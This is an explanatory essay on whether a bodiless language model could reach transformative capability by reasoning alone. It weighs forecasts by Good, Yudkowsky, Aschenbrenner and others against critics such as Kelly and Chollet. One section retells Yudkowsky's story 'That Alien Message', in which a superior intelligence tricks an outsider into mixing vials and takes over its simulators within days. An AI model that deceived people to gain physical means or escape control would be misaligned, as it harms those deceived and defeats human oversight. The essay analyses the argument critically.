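# Could a language model without a body reach transformative capability by reasoning alone?

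## The argument and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict what comes next in a text. These models answer questions, write software and work through mathematical problems, but they have no sensors or limbs. Forecasters disagree widely about whether such a system could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the disagreement stems from one assumption, that a machine that can reason well in general will work out whatever else it needs to know and do. This can be called the "figure out the rest" argument.

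Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, made nearly this argument at a public event in 2019. When an interviewer asked how OpenAI would earn money, Altman replied, as the journalist Brian Merchant recounts, that the company had made investors a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return".

Other versions make dated predictions about science and technology. Reed (2026) collects several of them in *The Goodhart Singularity* to argue against them. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, predicts that within a year of fully automating programming, AI companies will have systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task". Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* describes data centres full of automated researchers that improve their own methods until they can solve robotics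 and drone warfare too. In the most extreme version, technologies that would have taken humans centuries arrive in "months or weeks or days", a phrase Reed takes from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

Forecasts like these rarely spell out every step. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A system trained mainly on text comes to reason in general, including about problems that its training did not cover.
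2. What then separates it from transformative capability is missing knowledge and missing skill.
3. The system can infer that knowledge and skill from what it already has, or learn them by means within its reach.
4. This takes little time.

If all four hold, a text-trained system that reasons in general will soon have transformative capability, with or without a body.

None of the four premises is trivial. Reed doubts even premise 1, arguing that AI systems seem to get good at whatever they have the chance to practise, and that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam yet be nowhere near able to work as a lawyer. Premise 2 is less harmless than it looks, because it rules out obstacles other than a lack of knowledge. Some economists of AI think the main barrier to rapid change is the size of the economy, which even a machine that knew everything would still face. The argument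 depends most on premise 3, which joins two claims with "or", so a person can reject the first (inference from what the system has) and accept the second (learning by means within reach).

Premise 4 needs its own defence, since someone could accept the other three and still expect the process to take a century. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said there was a pretty good chance that by 2050 AI will have automated all intellectual activity and produced something like 10,000 years of progress instead of the ordinary 25. She said a typical economist expects a slightly larger population and somewhat better technology.

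### What counts as transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it "roughly and conceptually" as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Transformative capability, then, is the ability to change the world on that scale.

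Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgement and added a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways:

- It can fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people.
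- It can itself be the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The definition of "transformative" is more demanding than it sounds. Muehlhauser complains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers misunderstand it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. In his charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, the change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. The definition is also unclear about borderline cases. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions then in circulation and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, though the comparison with the two historical revolutions is at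 least more specific than talk of "radical changes" to welfare or power.

Karnofsky intends "transformative AI" to be, for the most part, a less restrictive term than three others that compare AI with humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perform any intellectual task a human can, high-level machine intelligence could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and a superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain. A system could lack many human abilities and still be transformative, because its effect might come from a few fields in which it outperforms people.

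That matters for a machine without a body, which would struggle with the test about jobs because so many jobs consist of handling things. Science looks more promising. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that analyses the literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. He does not say who runs the experiments. If human technicians do, the system fails the detailed test because it is not "unaided", yet it could still set off the transition that the rough definition describes. Karnofsky allows for such cases, since neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. The rough definition is the better guide to what a bodiless system could bring about.

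### Having no body, learning only from text, and observing nothing new

People who argue about "pure reasoning" in machines often have different limitations in mind. Three of them are worth keeping apart.

A system is *disembodied* if it has no sensors or limbs of its own and acts only through text, code or other people. The terms *text-only* and *multimodal* describe a model's training rather than its equipment. A text-only model has trained only on written text, while a multimodal model has also trained on images, sound or video. New observations are those that reach a system while it works, after training is over.

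Any one of these can hold without the others. A multimodal model may have learned from a few billion videos and still have no body. A text-only model whose written commands steer a robot arm effectively has a body, even though it has never seen an image. And a text-only model without a robot can ask a chemist to mix two liquids and describe what happens, and so learn something that no existing record contained.

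Text-only training, the lack of a body and the lack of new observations raise different objections. Doubts about text-only training are mostly about grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. Doubts about the missing body tend to be about physical skill. The worry about observation is that some facts may not follow from anything already on record, however good the reasoning. The fact that books leave out what sandpaper feels like is an objection to text-only models, but it would take a further argument to show that a multimodal model in a data centre cannot design a new battery.

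"Reasoning alone" also has two senses. In the *strict sense* it means thinking over existing records, with no new observation of the world. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a test that closely fits this sense in a conversation published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). The test is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said the answer for systems at the time of the conversation was "clearly no". Hassabis meant this as a test of creativity, and a failure would be hard to interpret here. The records of 1910 might not contain enough to derive the theory, or the system might not be creative enough to derive it from them. Only the first explanation would count against reasoning from records itself.

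In the *loose sense*, reasoning alone means having no body but being free to ask questions, run code and have others carry out experiments. Hassabis gives an example of this too. For more than twenty years he has wanted to build a simulation of a living cell realistic enough for scientists to try out experiments on it, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory. Scientists would explore ideas in the simulation and use the laboratory only to check the results. This goal is still distant. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's model of biological molecules, predicts how they interact in pairs, and Hassabis expects to need a model of a whole pathway before attempting even a yeast cell.

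In the strict sense, premise 3 is a very strong claim about how much existing records contain. If it is true, premise 4 follows fairly easily, because only the supply of computing limits how fast the system can think. The loose sense makes premise 3 far more believable but premise 4 harder to defend, since cell division and corrosion take time however fast the system thinks.

### Why consider a sealed reasoner at all

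Current frontier models read images, write and run code, and use tools such as search engines. Reed says AI agents already operate ordinary computer software, and that robotics will follow later. A text-only system shut off from the world is therefore an idealisation, somewhat like the frictionless plane in physics.

It is still a useful one, because each addition relaxes a particular limit. None of them gives the system limbs of its own. Training on images means that the model is no longer text-only. Running code yields new observations, but only of what programs do, and whether a simulated bridge stands depends on the assumptions somebody wrote into the simulation. A search engine mostly adds more records made by other people. Human assistants can act in the physical world, but only at human speed.

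If a sealed reasoner could reach transformative capability, the additions would be useful but not necessary. If it could not, we would need to know which addition supplies what was missing, and how quickly. Forecasts of very fast change depend on the answer, because on the view Reed argues against, most of the progress happens inside data centres before the rest of the economy has had time to adopt anything.

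### Where the idea comes from

Brooks's *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* describes, from a roboticist's standpoint, a 1948 paper in which Turing considered replacing a man part by part with television cameras, microphones, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms". Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but set it aside as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a "brain" that was "more or less without a body" could do, and he listed suitable fields: games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. A person can practise all of these at a desk. Turing's proposal was therefore much more modest than the "figure out the rest" argument, which extends the list to everything that matters.

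The statistician I. J. Good made that extension in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. After that there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", and medicine would make giant strides every month. The machines would also design simple robots, whose "brains" would probably stay in the main machines and communicate continually with the bodies. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. One of the volume's associate editors dissented in a note, arguing that human scientists might keep an advantage on some very hard problems, such as psychical research, because they could draw clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language". Psychical research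 now looks like a poor example, but critics still make much the same objection.

Three years later, Good (1965) published the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" By then he had relaxed his forecast, and thought it more probable than not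 that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage containing this forecast.

Good's reasoning is tighter than that of many of his successors because he starts with a machine that surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity. By definition, it has no intellectual gaps to fill. The modern argument starts with a system that reasons well but lacks much knowledge and skill, and it needs premise 3 to cover the difference. Quoting Good in support of premise 3 therefore assumes what is in dispute.

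DeepMind made the same idea its business plan. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis recalled pitching the company to investors in 2010 with the plan "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said the investors were confused, "but we really meant it". Step one meant building AGI. By "everything else" he meant all the big questions of science, along with medicine, and he now thinks the second step extends well beyond science.

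AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known scientific success, predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned to do so from about 150,000 structures that laboratories had painstakingly worked out over decades, and it has predicted some 200 million. Supporters of the argument can cite how much AlphaFold inferred, while critics can cite its dependence on laboratory measurements.

### Three positions

Those who accept the argument hold that general reasoning is the scarce ingredient of transformative capability, and that a system that has it will soon acquire the rest. Critics reject premise 3, and usually premise 4, because they think most useful knowledge and skill comes only from slow contact with the world. The writer Kevin Kelly has named the contrary belief "thinkism". An intermediate view is that a system needs no body of its own because it can direct existing people and instruments, and that it will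 then progress about as fast as they can work.

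## The case that reasoning can supply the rest

People who accept the "figure out the rest" argument have several reasons for it, including these four: people waste most of the evidence they have, human brains turned out to be far more general than evolution required, nobody has read the whole scientific literature, and a missing skill is one more thing to engineer. A person can reject one of these reasons and still accept another. For example, someone could doubt that a machine can work out physics from a video of an apple and still expect it to learn to fold laundry within a few years.

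### Getting more out of less data

The best-known case for the first of these is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. The changes stop after about a month and a half. Read as a binary code, they amount to 4,194,304 bits.

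Most of the planet's best minds work on the message. They notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide and 256 deep. Years later, two theories survive. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space but none of the leading automaton theories. The physicists learn about acceleration from the third grid. By the fifth, they can roughly predict what they will see.

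The grids turn out to be frames of a picture sent by aliens who think very slowly, aren't very bright, and probably run our universe as a simulation. Humanity persuades the aliens to give it Internet access, reads their physics papers, and solves their equivalent of protein folding. It then pays someone it has tricked to mix some vials, which produce the first of several generations of tiny machines, and the whole takeover lasts three alien days.

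Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank it below Newton's theory.

A story can't be evidence for this claim, since its author decides what the bits reveal, but it can show what the claim amounts to. In this story, the claim is less extreme than its reputation suggests. After a decade of thought, a planet of geniuses still has two possible theories and needs new data to choose between them. The takeover also depends on alien experiments and alien laboratories. Humanity relies on reasoning alone in the strict sense early in the story, but only in the loose sense by the end.

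### Counting bits

The story rests on simple arithmetic. If the answer to a yes/no question would be "yes" under exactly half of a list of equally likely hypotheses, either answer eliminates half the list and provides one bit of information. Ten such answers shorten the list by a factor of 1,024 and twenty by a factor of 1,048,576, so twenty well-chosen observations can single out one hypothesis in about a million.

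By this reckoning, identifying the laws of physics seems to require little data. If a theory takes a thousand characters to write down, at eight bits per character, then 8,000 ideal observations, each providing one bit, would pick it out from all possible texts of that length. An ordinary photograph contains millions of bits.

A yes-or-no observation is ideal only when both answers are equally likely. If *p* is the probability of a "yes", the answer gives on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This is one full bit when *p* is a half, but only about 0.08 bits when one answer is 99 per cent certain in advance. Twenty independent observations of that predictable kind give about 1.6 bits in total, enough to cut the list to about a third of its length.

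Yudkowsky himself points out that no bit can be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. He objects that people hear there is a limit and assume it must be near what humans achieve.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in a 2023 essay on whether a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from a falling apple. He agrees that the first few frames are very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, and markings vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. A machine could infer from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. But the gains shrink quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Some forces, such as the gravitational pull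 between two apples, are too weak to show up on a webcam.

The questions also have to be well chosen. A player of twenty questions picks them freely, and a scientist picks them by designing experiments, but someone who only reads old records gets answers to whatever earlier researchers happened to ask.

### The ideal reasoner that nobody can build

Yudkowsky measures Einstein against Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method for learning from data. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Each new observation rules out the programs whose output conflicts with it. The method then predicts the next observation by taking a weighted average over the remaining programs.

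This makes the trade-off between simplicity and evidence exact. A theory that takes twenty more bits to write down than its rival starts about a million times less probable, and needs roughly twenty bits of evidence in its favor to become equally probable. General relativity could therefore be on the list of theories from the start and move up as the frames came in.

No computer can carry out the recipe, because the tally of surviving programs would never be complete. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which will eventually produce an output and which will run forever. Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine infinite computing power, and says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come remotely close to using its data efficiently.

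Solomonoff induction makes it very plausible that existing data contain much more than people have extracted, but it leaves open how much of the rest a machine could extract using computers that people could feasibly build. Perhaps most of the easy inferences have been made and the others require astronomical amounts of computing, though human scientists are few, forgetful and busy, so it would be odd if they had happened to stop just where the easy inferences run out.

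There is little evidence from actual systems. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), the British research funder ARIA introduced a project to test AI systems in invented universes. ARIA said there is continuing debate about whether current models can infer genuinely new rules, however much computing power they have. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version of Hassabis's 1910 test. In this version, a committee picks a past breakthrough and the system receives only the knowledge that preceded it.

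### Must a fast thinker wait for slow experiments?

Suppose a machine has extracted all it can from the records and still needs more information. If it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, it could do nearly three years' worth of human thinking while waiting for a one-day test to finish.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take up this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first concede that even a civilisation of brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results. By analogy, if a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, a car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

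They then argue that reasoning can replace much of the testing. The machine may find that old observations already contain the answer, or it can build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. If it does need a test, it can look for a quicker one that is just as reliable, run many quick and unreliable ones side by side, or combine several into one experiment and separate their effects by reasoning. It can also build faster equipment. Their example is ordering from a laboratory a single bacterium that carries the genes for making every drug of interest, instead of ordering the drugs separately.

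Most of this supports the loose sense. Rereading old data avoids new tests, and so does building a device that works under all ten guesses, though somebody still has to build it. Everything else on the list needs a laboratory and, at first, people to work in it.

The historical examples offer mixed evidence. The Human Genome Project was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods. This suggests that good methods can save a lot of time, but the fast stretch followed about eleven years of slower work, and the whole project took only about an eighth less time than planned.

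Relativity is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that Einstein's theory waited eight years for a test on new data, the solar eclipse of May 1919. (Einstein completed the theory only in 1915, so the wait for the finished version was shorter.) They argue that the delay blocked no real progress, because the theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. They also argue that scientists prefer new predictions partly to guard against hindsight bias and cheating, and that a better reasoner would need that safeguard less.

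This seems right about Mercury, where old records did settle a new question. The records were good enough because astronomers had measured the planet's position with precise telescopes for a very long time. Where no such measurements exist, the wait can be long. The roboticist Brooks points to gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and scientists first detected in 2015. In 1967, Rainer Weiss sketched the method that eventually worked. Lasers and computers were already in wide commercial use by then, but detection still took another 48 years. A faster thinker would presumably have shortened that time, but it is hard to say by how much.

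Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experiments may limit how quickly an AI can act, but probably much less than people intuitively expect. This claim is much more modest, and harder to refute, than the claim that an AI could derive physics from an apple.

### What human brains turned out to be able to do

The argument from human generality starts from the fact that natural selection shaped human brains for finding food, raising children and getting along in small groups. People with those brains went on to master rocketry and chemistry, which played no part in that selection, so the brain's problem-solving ability must extend far beyond the problems that shaped it. A machine with the same ability, the argument runs, would not need separate training for each field.

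The first premise of Soares's *Four Background Claims* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, is that humans have a general ability to solve problems across diverse domains. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger uses the same idea to define general intelligence as whatever lets people do astrophysics and category theory despite "literally zero selection pressure" for either. The roboticist Hans Moravec gives a more sympathetic version in a chapter called *Escape Velocity* (1998). He compares a village with Manhattan and a stone axe with a microchip, and credits the flexibility of our ancestral design for many people's ability to live with both skyscrapers and chips.

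The obvious reply is that mastering chemistry took very many brains, working over centuries with furnaces, balances and a great many failed experiments. People with much the same brains had lived for tens of thousands of years with almost no chemistry. The economic historian DeLong describes human achievement as the work of a collective intelligence, built out of gossip, exchange, bureaucracy and the passing of knowledge from one generation to the next. On this view, general ability belongs to the collective as much as to the brain, so copying a brain wouldn't be enough to reproduce it.

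Supporters of the argument reply, with good reason, that a machine can be a collective too. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner estimates how large that collective could be. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text, often a word) and that AI companies will have tens of millions of specialised chips by 2027. He concludes that they could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon speed each one up to between ten and a hundred times human pace. At a hundred times human pace, a year's thinking would take a few days. A company would also need to train only one of these researchers, which it could then copy, whereas every human chemist has to be trained separately.

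Yudkowsky gives an example in which speed did replace accumulated human experience. In *AGI Ruin* he recalls that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. But a computer can play Go without a physical board, and the rules determine the winner instantly and with certainty, so the program can immediately play again. In chemistry, the result has to come from an experiment with real chemicals.

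So the rejoinder accounts for the number of people and the years they spent thinking, but not for the furnaces and balances. Aschenbrenner seems to accept this. When he describes how AI would compress a century of research into years, he grants that Einstein alone couldn't have built a semiconductor industry, and his billion artificial workers include robot technicians.

The argument also supports only a limited conclusion about language models. Human brains show that a physical system can have very general problem-solving ability, but not that predicting text produces it, and every human who has it grew up with a body.

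### Reading everything

Scientists have published the results of millions of experiments, and no one can read more than a small fraction of them. A battery designer may need a measurement that a biologist has already published in a journal the designer has never heard of. A model trained on both fields' papers could make the connection without a new experiment.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to have read every paper in every field, which would make them "perfectly interdisciplinary", and he expects this reading to improve their judgement as well as their knowledge. He describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept suggesting experiments to a senior researcher. The researcher would reply that there was no need to run them, having already predicted the results. An AI that had studied every experiment ever run at the company might predict results far better, and developers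 could train it to do this using the outcomes of millions of machine-learning experiments.

The senior researcher's judgement in this example came from years of running experiments rather than from reading. A later passage in the same chapter is a bigger problem for the argument. Aschenbrenner says that academic researchers contribute so little to the best AI systems partly because they lack the large body of detailed knowledge about training that has built up inside the companies. If published papers omit that much in a field where the experiments consist of code, they probably omit at least as much in fields where success depends on manual skill and clean equipment.

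A machine working inside a company could also have the company's internal records, so the omission matters most for a system that has only public text. And an incomplete literature can still contain many connections that nobody has noticed. The argument works only if many of those connections are important, and Aschenbrenner doesn't try to estimate how many there are or how many matter.

### Missing skill as an engineering problem

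The remaining argument is that if a machine reasons superbly but can't do physical tasks such as tying a shoelace, fixing that is a research project. It requires designing a better robot or a better program to control one, and design is the kind of work the machine excels at.

The idea is older than language models. In an article for Scientific American, Moravec wrote that the obstacle was the artificial brain rather than the mechanical body, since industrial robots already had arms good enough for manual work. He expected human-sized robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard to be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010, which proved too early, and a fully general-purpose robot to follow by 2040.

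Aschenbrenner calls robotics "primarily an ML algorithms problem", meaning a problem of machine learning more than of hardware. He attributes the delay in robotics to the lack of a collection of robot movements comparable to the Internet text that language models could learn from. He thinks researchers can get around this by starting from multimodal models and adding simulated practice, and that if humans don't solve the problem first, hundreds of millions of automated researchers will.

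Aschenbrenner does expect some delay, because testing in the physical world is slower than testing in simulation, and people will have to build the first robots before robots can build their own factories. He puts the total delay at a few years at most. In the meantime, AI systems would direct human workers, so the factories would have manual labor throughout. The New Atlantis reports that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside the essay, so he had a financial interest in forecasts of this kind. That interest is a reason to check his numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong.

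Later statements of the claim are mostly shorter and vaguer. The essay *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the amount of thinking done by machines triples every year, it will grow nearly 60,000-fold in a decade, and says that progress on this scale is "likely to lead to advances in robotics and engineering". Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to AI itself in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another part of their 2025 supplement. They write that researchers will probably surmount any remaining obstacles, because researchers have a good record and there are far more of them than in 2012. This argument extrapolates from the field's past success and leaves open which obstacles more researchers can remove.

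A recent version of this argument comes from a reader's comment on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control after hours of practice, and the commenter argues that an AI that couldn't do at least as well wouldn't be superintelligent. A research programme in robot control may therefore be unnecessary, because the AI could drive the robots itself.

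Remote control tests a robot's hardware separately from the skill of its operator. If a person can do a chore through a robot, the robot's motors and sensors are already good enough for it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the human operator brings a lifetime of handling objects to those few hours of practice. It also doesn't cover jobs that human operators can't do. According to the article, whose theme is that robotics is more than an intelligence problem, a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one of the robot hands it describes has 17 sensors and another has 94. Better sensors need new materials, and someone has to make those materials and test them until they wear out to learn how long they last.

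### Which premises the arguments support

The argument from underused data supports the first half of premise 3, that a system can infer what it lacks from what it already has. It supports premise 4 only if the inference takes a practical amount of computation, which the uncomputable ideal cannot establish. The argument from reading everything supports the same half of premise 3 with a much weaker assumption about the reasoner, which has to connect known results rather than infer new laws from a few pictures. It also makes a short timetable more plausible, at least for discoveries that need no further testing.

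Human generality bears on premise 1 because it shows that general problem-solving is physically possible. It also bears on the second half of premise 3, about learning by means within reach, because people learned chemistry by doing chemistry. The rejoinder about speed and copies is really a defence of premise 4.

The engineering argument supports premise 2 because it treats a missing skill as missing knowledge of how to build or control something. It also supports the second half of premise 3, and Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few years is one of the rare attempts to quantify premise 4. The engineering argument can hold even if the claim about the falling apple is completely wrong, since it allows the machine to run tests, give orders and wait for parts. A critic who shows that some facts don't follow from existing records has therefore answered Yudkowsky's webcam argument, but would still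 have to show that the tests are slow or that the machine couldn't get anyone to run them.

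## The case that thinking is not enough, and why critics call the argument lazy

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made an early case that thinking is not enough in *Thinkism*, an essay he posted on his blog, The Technium, in late 2008. He sees nothing that would stop people from building a machine smarter than themselves, and he thinks one might well exist by 2045. But he argues that "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

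Kelly is replying to a scenario in which a new machine absorbs the Internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design proteins in a few more. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced devices. Kelly says this confuses intelligence with work. He calls the mistake "thinkism", the belief that someone can solve a problem just by thinking about it smartly enough.

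His main example is ageing. He writes that no amount of thought will reveal how a cell ages or how telomeres (the protective ends of chromosomes) fall off, and that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about the entire scientific literature. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. He argues that a machine also couldn't produce a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about every past nuclear fission experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

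These examples mix a claim about missing data with a claim about time. The collider example is about data, but it slightly overstates the point, since physicists sometimes learn from old measurements, as Einstein did from Mercury's orbit. The ageing example involves both claims. The fusion example is the weakest. Fission splits nuclei instead of joining them, so its records are the wrong ones to study, and a day is a very short deadline.

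Kelly also says that useful AI must be "embodied in the world". But he then asks for experiments, prototypes and failures, and a machine without a body could get all of those by having people do the building. His essay is therefore a strong objection to reasoning alone in the strict sense. Against the loose sense, it is mainly an objection about speed, and he still expects AI to accelerate discovery and to ask questions no human would ask.

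In 2017, Kelly added an argument about simulation. A simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out. Somebody then has to check that the omission doesn't matter, and the check runs at the speed of the real thing.

### Old evidence and faster experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much evidence a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can be done faster than people are used to.

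Some inventions came surprisingly late. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight took place in 1783. An Assyrian lens survives from about 2,700 years ago, but the microscope came more than two thousand years later. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity for another 1,400 years. This is decent evidence that people can have all the pieces of a discovery and fail to put them together. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the examples were chosen in hindsight. Even a Roman who thought of the balloon would still have had to build and test one.

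Another example is a portrait of Napoleon only six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits, which half the people in one study recognised. The viewers had seen Napoleon before, and picking one face out of 4,096 familiar ones takes only 12 bits. Someone who had never seen him would have learned almost nothing about his appearance from the portrait. The example mostly shows how much a mind can do with a small clue once it has plenty of earlier evidence.

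*Think Twice* suggests speeding up research with quicker, better-chosen and simultaneous experiments, much as Yudkowsky and Soares later did, and adds that each experiment could use less material. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds per cycle, using 23 nanolitres of each. It also points to the Second World War, when it says radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within six years. However, radar and the jet engine both existed before the war, and the paper's estimate that innovation ran three or four times faster than before is an intuition. The wartime projects also used enormous numbers of people and factories.

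Running experiments side by side helps when there are too many candidates to test, but it doesn't shorten any single test. If a drug's effect on human lifespan takes thirty years to show, 1,536 simultaneous trials also take thirty years. Researchers could avoid the wait by finding an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that predicts the outcome. Old patient records might already contain one, but if they don't, showing that a sign is reliable also takes a long trial.

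The reply to Kelly's point about simulation is better. Once experiments have confirmed a model, its users can run it as fast as they like without repeating the experiments. Engineers design large bridges from known physical laws without first building each one to see whether it stands. So some of the slow checking has to be done only once, though nobody has yet done it for the human cell.

*Think Twice* accepts that physical experiments will remain necessary, and Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science. They disagree about how large the speed-up will be, and neither has a measurement of it.

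### A brain in a jar

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, made a more philosophical objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without regard to its body and surroundings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length and answers it passage by passage.

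Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, as an octopus is in being an octopus, and a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

MIRI's answer to the theorem uses a rule for predicting coin flips. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely should, after *M* heads and *N* tails, give the next flip a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of landing heads. This is one half before any flips, five sixths after four heads in a row, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule's predictions approach the true bias of any coin, and they lose little accuracy if the coin is fair. The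 rule would be useless in a world where every sequence of flips was equally likely, because past flips would carry no information about future ones. The theorem averages over worlds like that. The actual world has regularities, so a method can be general enough to be useful in it without working in every conceivable world.

This part of Chollet's argument fails, I. e. the theorem can't show that a broadly capable machine is impossible.

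His argument from experience is harder to dismiss. He says that children who grow up without human company don't acquire language or ordinary human abilities, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a vocabulary of perhaps 5,000 words. If intelligence depends so heavily on surroundings, a better brain in the same surroundings may not achieve much more.

MIRI agrees that any mind needs some experience to get from general ability to a specific skill, but disputes that it must need a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. This is a fair point, but we still don't know how much experience each skill requires. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days, but learning Go requires no physical experiments. The same is true of Yudkowsky's example of AlphaZero.

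Chollet also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve its major problems, so power can't grow in proportion to intelligence. MIRI replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that the cleverest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets didn't show that humans couldn't reach the Moon. That seems right, since we can learn little about what a very different brain could do from the small range of human brains. For the same reason, that range doesn't support large claims about such a brain.

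### What laziness would mean

"Lazy" is a loose word for a complaint that critics usually put in other terms. The roboticist Brooks calls a similar style of argument "faith-based". In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly calls thinkism a fallacy and says clever people like the idea because they credit their own success to being clever. He may be right about why they believe it, but that doesn't show the idea is false. Critics who call the argument lazy need to identify the work it leaves undone.

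One thing missing from the argument is a mechanism. When Altman promised to ask the machine for a way to make money, for example, he didn't explain what the machine would do, so listeners couldn't check whether the plan needed customers, factories or a change in the law.

Many versions of the argument are more specific than this, so critics can examine them, though they may be wrong. The scenario that Kelly ridicules goes from protein design to mail-order laboratories to self-assembling devices, and someone who knows biochemistry can say which step looks doubtful. Aschenbrenner also names what robots lack and suggests a way to make up for it.

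### Whether one skill turns into another

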